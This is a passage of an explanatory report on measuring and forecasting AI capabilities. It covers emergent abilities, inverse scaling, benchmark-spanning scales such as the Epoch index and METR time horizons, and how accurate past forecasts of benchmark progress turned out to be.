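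Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They used ten copies of each size, saved at points throughout training. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers followed by the start of a repetition, which it had to continue. The probability of the right number stayed very low for most of the training and then shot up, at a different time in each copy. All ten copies at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smallest copies never did.

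The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the network that controls which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model had been missing those patterns. However, each task in the main experiments was a single test item, and the models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

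Abrupt changes during training can also reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched back and forth between ways of answering on a set of specially built tests, even when the researchers measured probabilities. The same models were stable on ten common datasets, so this switching is not typical of ordinary benchmarks.

Schaeffer's explanation therefore accounts for some jumps but not all. *Random Scaling* also complicates the opposing view, because a model smaller than the first one to succeed may be able to succeed too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that researchers can predict a larger model's loss well but have had much less success predicting particular skills.

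### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fell as models grew. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that researchers ran to collect examples. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none met the standard for a first or second prize. In every winning task, workers from Surge AI gave the expected answers on at least 98% of the items they checked, so the falling scores didn't come from bad answer keys.

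One winner tested negation. It used 300 multiple-choice questions with "not" added after the word "is", which reversed the right answer. In one question, the solver has to choose what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". Small models scored near chance, and many larger ones scored below it because they chose answers like "dog".

McKenzie and colleagues explain this with a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. In this example, the distractor task is to say what a beagle *is*. A small model can do neither task. A medium-sized one has learned that beagles are dogs but overlooks the "not", so its extra knowledge leads it to the wrong answer. An even larger model might do both tasks. If three such models scored 50%, 10% and 95%, someone who saw only the first two scores would predict that the third model would do even worse.

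Other winning tasks set an instruction against something the model had learned from its training text:

| Task | What the model has to do | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "Fonder" |
| Redefine | Give the first digit of π after a prompt that sets π to 462 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake | The corrected spelling |

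A larger model has learned the proverb and the usual value of π more firmly, which makes them harder to override. People know them too, but the workers had no trouble following the instructions.

Worked examples in a prompt can also mislead a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. In every example, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the final question breaks that pattern. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet was still bad, with an average loss of $89.50, but a model that has learned to go by the result will answer that it was worth taking.

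Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. Its largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four tasks.

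Even when scores fell and then rose again with model size, the largest model had not always solved the task. On the negation questions, the upturn was slight, and PaLM's largest version still did worse than its smallest. PaLM's score rose steadily with size only when the prompt included an example with worked reasoning. The later GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one of the logic tasks but scored below chance on Memo Trap, lower than every GPT-3 model.

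Random variation between training runs can also distort the trend in average scores. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer models succeeded at those sizes, even though the successful ones kept improving.

So neither a falling curve nor a flat one is a safe guide to what a much larger model will do.

### How long does it take to cross the human range?

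People differ greatly in skill, so machines may take years to go from the level of a beginner to that of the best or best-trained people. AI Impacts, the research group that collected the untrained ImageNet scores, estimated how long this took for several tasks.

Machines took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person on ImageNet, and only three more to reach that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts. The first period runs from LeNet, an early image network, in 1998 to AlexNet in 2012. Its starting point is rather arbitrary, because the ImageNet contest didn't exist until 2010. The second period, from 2012 to 2015, is better documented.

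Games took much longer:

| Task | Years from beginner to top human level | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3 | 2012 to 2015 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | About 20, to the level of a strong professional | |
| Go | Over 30 | Before 1987 to 2017 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 38, and at least 33 | About 1956 to 1994 |
| Chess | About 49 | |

The StarCraft row comes from a summary by AI Impacts (2020), and the Go figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

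AI Impacts acknowledges in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) that the record for draughts is patchy. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television in 1956, but it is unclear how well it played. It is also debatable when programs overtook the best humans. In 1994 the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. After six draws Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a match.

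These differences partly reflect how wide the human range is. On ImageNet, the median untrained person had an error rate of 19% and Karpathy had one of 5.1%, a gap of less than two halvings. Contest winners halved their error rate about twice between 2012 and 2015. In chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human ratings between about 800 and 2,882 on the Elo scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent, and the human range spans about five such gaps.

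Few people practise ImageNet, while thousands have devoted their lives to chess. The three years might have been longer with better human competitors.

A machine that scores just below "human level" can therefore be months or decades away from passing people. In 2014 GoogLeNet's error rate was 1.6 points higher than Karpathy's, and within months Microsoft reported a lower rate than his. In 1962 Samuel's program beat a man who became state champion of Connecticut four years later, but no program matched Tinsley until 1994. To estimate the time left, we need to know which people set the baseline, how much better the best people are, and how fast recent systems have been improving on a suitable metric.

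### Scales that outlast a single test

A benchmark separates systems only while their scores lie between its floor and its ceiling. To track progress for longer, researchers have combined many tests into one scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. It assumes that a model's expected score is

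$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

and finds the values that fit the published results best. Models that have never taken the same test can then have a place on the same scale, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI fixed the units by setting GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.15, one with a difficulty of 120 and the other with 155. The formula predicts these scores:

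| | Model at 150 | Model at 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier benchmark (120) | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harder benchmark (155) | 32% | 86% |

Scores on the easier benchmark are close to the maximum and barely separate the two, while scores on the harder one separate them clearly. As scores on old tests approach the maximum, new tests can replace them without breaking the series.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, and records which tasks a model completes. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the length of the task:

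$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, because task length is measured by how long a person takes.

The table shows how both measures have risen:

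| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the latest index value. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year.

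METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Two months later, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figure in the table predates that correction.

METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As with earlier benchmarks, the tasks are now too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The value for Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower limit, and METR does not appear to have published a value for GPT-6 Astra.

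A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. If $b$ were 0.6, a model with GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 43 minutes.

Neither scale is designed to find failures on simple tasks. The Epoch index has no human baseline and sets a benchmark's difficulty by how models score. ClockBench, where people read clocks far better than models did, would therefore count as a hard test, just like an advanced mathematics test with the same model scores.

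METR's curve gives models a higher chance of success on tasks that take people less time. With the same $b$ of 0.6, it would give GPT-5 about a 99.9% chance on a task that takes a person five seconds. Reading a clock takes about that long, yet in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, every model tested on ClockBench misread most of the clocks. METR's tasks don't include clock reading, so these failures don't affect the time horizon.

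## How well have people forecast benchmark progress?

Few people have published dated forecasts of benchmark scores that can be checked against the results. Most of those who have done so since 2021 expected slower progress than occurred, though some expected faster.

### The MATH forecast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. Steinhardt's post *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

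| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying small pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The forecasters also estimated the probability of other scores. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges they had given a 90% chance.

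The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected 52% as early as 2025, but Google's Minerva nearly reached that score three years ahead of time, with 50.3%. Minerva was a language model with extra training on mathematical text, and it wrote out its steps and took a majority vote among its answers. The MATH paper had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, progress would require better algorithms. The paper was right that size alone wouldn't be enough, but the better methods arrived within about 18 months.

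Google published the result on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. This makes the 38-point miss look less bad, but the forecasters should still have given a sudden jump more than a tiny chance, because few people had yet tried to solve MATH with language models and another benchmark had already seen a large jump. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

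Weak incentives could explain some of the error, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

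### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and he evaluated them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and he had put a 41% chance on a lower score. On MMLU, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and he had put a 66% chance on a lower score. The combined forecast of users on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than his.

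Hypermind's forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because of larger, better-trained models, but forgot that larger models usually train on more data too. He cautions that two forecasts are a small sample.

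Some people also know results long before the public does. One forecaster skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Forecasting the best published score therefore partly means predicting what companies have finished but not yet announced.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

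| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The experts did better on these four questions, but both groups underestimated progress. They overestimated progress in carbon capture, expecting machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million.

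Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat extending the trend. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

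### Is the bias still there in 2026?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

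That result rests on very few problems. A reader commented that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and a lucky result is more likely to count because the question uses the best score of any model. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but it is less certain than the score suggests that ability jumped by that much.

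A second case is the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon, here the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

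The panel may have relied on an old trend. If the horizon doubled every 196 days, its average pace since 2019, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.7 by the end of December. At the pace since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would reach nearly 11 hours. METR measured both rates on the 50% horizon, so the comparison is rough, but the panel's forecasts are much closer to the slower trend.

### Milestones from 2016

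In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The table gives the median year by which they expected a 50% chance of success:

| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | About 2024 | Achieved earlier, by language models |
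| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Probably achieved by 2023, with GPT-4 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Looks far too late |

The judgement on the last row relies partly on the 2025 Olympiad result, which came from a different contest for school students. No referee has ruled on whether these milestones were met, and people could disagree about what counts as "a high grade".

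The researchers were too optimistic about a robot and too pessimistic about language and mathematics, but four hand-picked milestones can't establish a pattern. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half of such milestones would arrive after their median predicted dates. In a report on later surveys, Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

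### Forecasts that were too fast

Metaculus users gave about a 90% chance that an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet about combining objects in pictures by the end of 2023. The question resolved "no" because the best model passed only two of the five prompts when judges tested it in January 2024. The miss shows that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. It doesn't prove that they were overconfident, since good forecasters will be wrong on one in ten of the questions they give a 90% chance. Alexander's premature claim of victory in 2022 may have made the remaining work look easier than it was.

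A 2025 survey by AI Digest produced another overestimate, along with some very accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of its 421 participants with the best scores at the end of the year. Figures in brackets include OpenAI's o3, whose results appeared around the time of the survey:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
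|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The participants were mostly early-career people who followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They would probably have done worse in a year of slow progress, so their success doesn't show that such a group's forecasts are generally reliable.

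On Cybench, some forecasters had thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that a model was dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected scores to approach the maximum quickly, as they often do once models start to make progress on a benchmark. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But in a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged the quality of the tests rather than the ability of the models.

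### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Most of these forecasts relied on judgement. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden instead calculated how larger versions of GPT-3 would score. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes, and he used them as follows:

1. He normalised each score between guessing and the best possible result, which he put about 5% above the human baseline when there was one.
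2. He averaged the benchmarks within each of 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, then averaged the categories. Otherwise arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, would have dominated the result.
3. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text.
4. He fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the points and extended both to lower losses.
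5. He used known scaling laws to estimate how many parameters and how much data and computation a model would need to reach each loss.

He plotted against loss instead of size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was far more data than the small models needed, so they did unusually well compared with the largest. A plot against size would understate how much a larger model improves when it is also trained on more data. The method depends on two models with the same loss getting about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

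The S-shaped curve has the same form as the one in the Epoch index, but with the loss on a logarithmic scale in place of a model's capability. If a score rises from 30% to 50% over one step along that scale, the line and the curve both predict 70% after the next step. One step later, the line predicts 90% and the curve about 84%, and after another step the line gives an impossible 110%. Finnveden thought the curve was the more sensible central guess, but more likely to be too low than too high.

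To convert the loss into computation, he used the approximation

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

Finnveden concluded that nearly perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought 100,000 to a million times more would probably be enough. He expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to bring the cost down a lot.

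### The check against PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In 2023 Finnveden added two new models to his graphs. He also replaced the scaling law with a newer one, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model:

$$\text{reducible loss} = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

No model can predict text perfectly, so reducible loss is only the part of the loss that a better model could remove. According to a leak, Google's PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. With those figures, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.17, with 0.049 from the parameter term and 0.125 from the data term. The data term is more than two thirds of the total, so additional data would have helped more than additional parameters.

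PaLM 2's average score was close to the trend from GPT-3 and the first PaLM. For GPT-4, Finnveden had results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had used before:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science | Higher |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | About the same |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Lower |
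| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | Lower |

The average was right on the trend. Finnveden had expected slightly better results because OpenAI had presumably improved its methods since GPT-3. GPT-4 fell short on DROP even though OpenAI had found parts of that benchmark in the model's training data, which should have raised the score if it had any effect.

This is good evidence that average scores follow training computation, but it is not a test of the 2020 forecast as Finnveden first made it. The Chinchilla law shows how to reach the same loss with less computation, so even before he added any new models, the revised graphs predicted faster progress. He also had to use outside estimates of how much computation was used to train GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The method predicts what score a model of a given size will get, not when somebody will build it. Predicting the date also requires forecasting spending,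 chip prices and better training methods.

### When does scale predict a score?

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) extended this approach to 36 model sizes from 11 designs, covering a 100,000-fold range in computation. Overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve.

Average scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and each jumps from 0% to 100% at a different model size, the average will rise smoothly, and someone who can forecast it well may have no idea which task will jump next. In Finnveden's data, scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose quickly. On Adversarial NLI, only the largest GPT-3 model had begun to score above chance, so he didn't try to extrapolate it.

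Extrapolation is least reliable when all the known scores are close to chance, because they contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise or how steeply. Scores in the middle of the range help more, but the S-shaped curve is symmetrical, so it still makes the questionable assumption that the speed at which scores rise from chance determines how fast they approach the maximum. A critic of the 2023 graphs recommended a more flexible curve, and Finnveden accepted that the early speed may be a poor guide to the later one. He thought his data were too noisy to extrapolate from the last few points alone, but suggested fitting a separate curve to the scores above about 50%.

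A change of method can also break a trend based on model size. For example, asking GPT-3 to reason step by step greatly raised its scores on arithmetic word problems with no change to the model. A forecast based on smaller models therefore applies only if testers keep using similar prompts and tools and developers keep using similar training, and neither condition held for the 2022 MATH result.

### Which methods have a measured record?

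| Method | What has resolved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend over time | FRI's 38 questions from 2022, most of them not about AI benchmarks | More accurate than typical individual forecasters |
| Extrapolating from training computation | Finnveden's comparison with PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | Averages close to the trend, single benchmarks less so |
| Judgement of experts and crowds | Dozens of questions since 2021 | Often too slow on AI benchmarks, but close on several in 2025 |
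| Inference from a list of failures | Very few dated predictions | No record good enough to measure accuracy |

Researchers have also forecast how quickly AI's own forecasting will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters on real questions. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.81. In October 2025, FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future* found that models were improving by about 0.016 points a year and, at that rate, would match superforecasters in about a year. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.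 The trend forecast was about right, though there may have been too little data to detect a small gap.

Lists of failures are hard to score because they rarely include a date or a probability. Andrej Karpathy's 2012 list of what a computer would need to understand a photograph had neither. Marcus did attach dates to some of his predictions, but his opponent also expected the only one whose date has passed, about finding errors in GPT-4. A list can still help a forecaster choose what to ask about. To test the method, a forecaster would have to name a set of failures, give the probability that each will last until a given date, and include some that they expect to disappear.

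*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of each forecaster's accuracy. Researchers can use these records to identify the people and methods that do better on short-term questions. No one yet knows whether the same people will be better at predicting the more distant future. In FRI's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century.

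### Scores and usefulness

The participants in the 2025 survey were worse at predicting AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also describes the group's forecasts as about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

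Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on old data, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Revenue is also only a rough measure of usefulness, since customers may pay for a tool before they know how much it helps.

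Real-world milestones can be hard to judge even afterwards. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. During the summer, the author decided that the forecast had failed, but on closer inspection found the outcome more ambiguous.

Correctly forecasting a benchmark score may not help much in predicting what work AI can do, because benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. On RE-Bench, the best system passed the experts' baseline in 2025, as forecasters had expected. But Epoch AI points out that its tasks give clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In 2020, Finnveden similarly expected a model with nearly perfect benchmark scores to be able to automate much customer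 service and routine office work, but probably not most of the economy. He thought even the easier changes could take years to spread.

Experts who underestimate benchmark scores aren't necessarily wrong about later milestones. In FRI's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. FRI's definition requires a system to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to such work could raise their benchmark forecasts and keep the same date. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.
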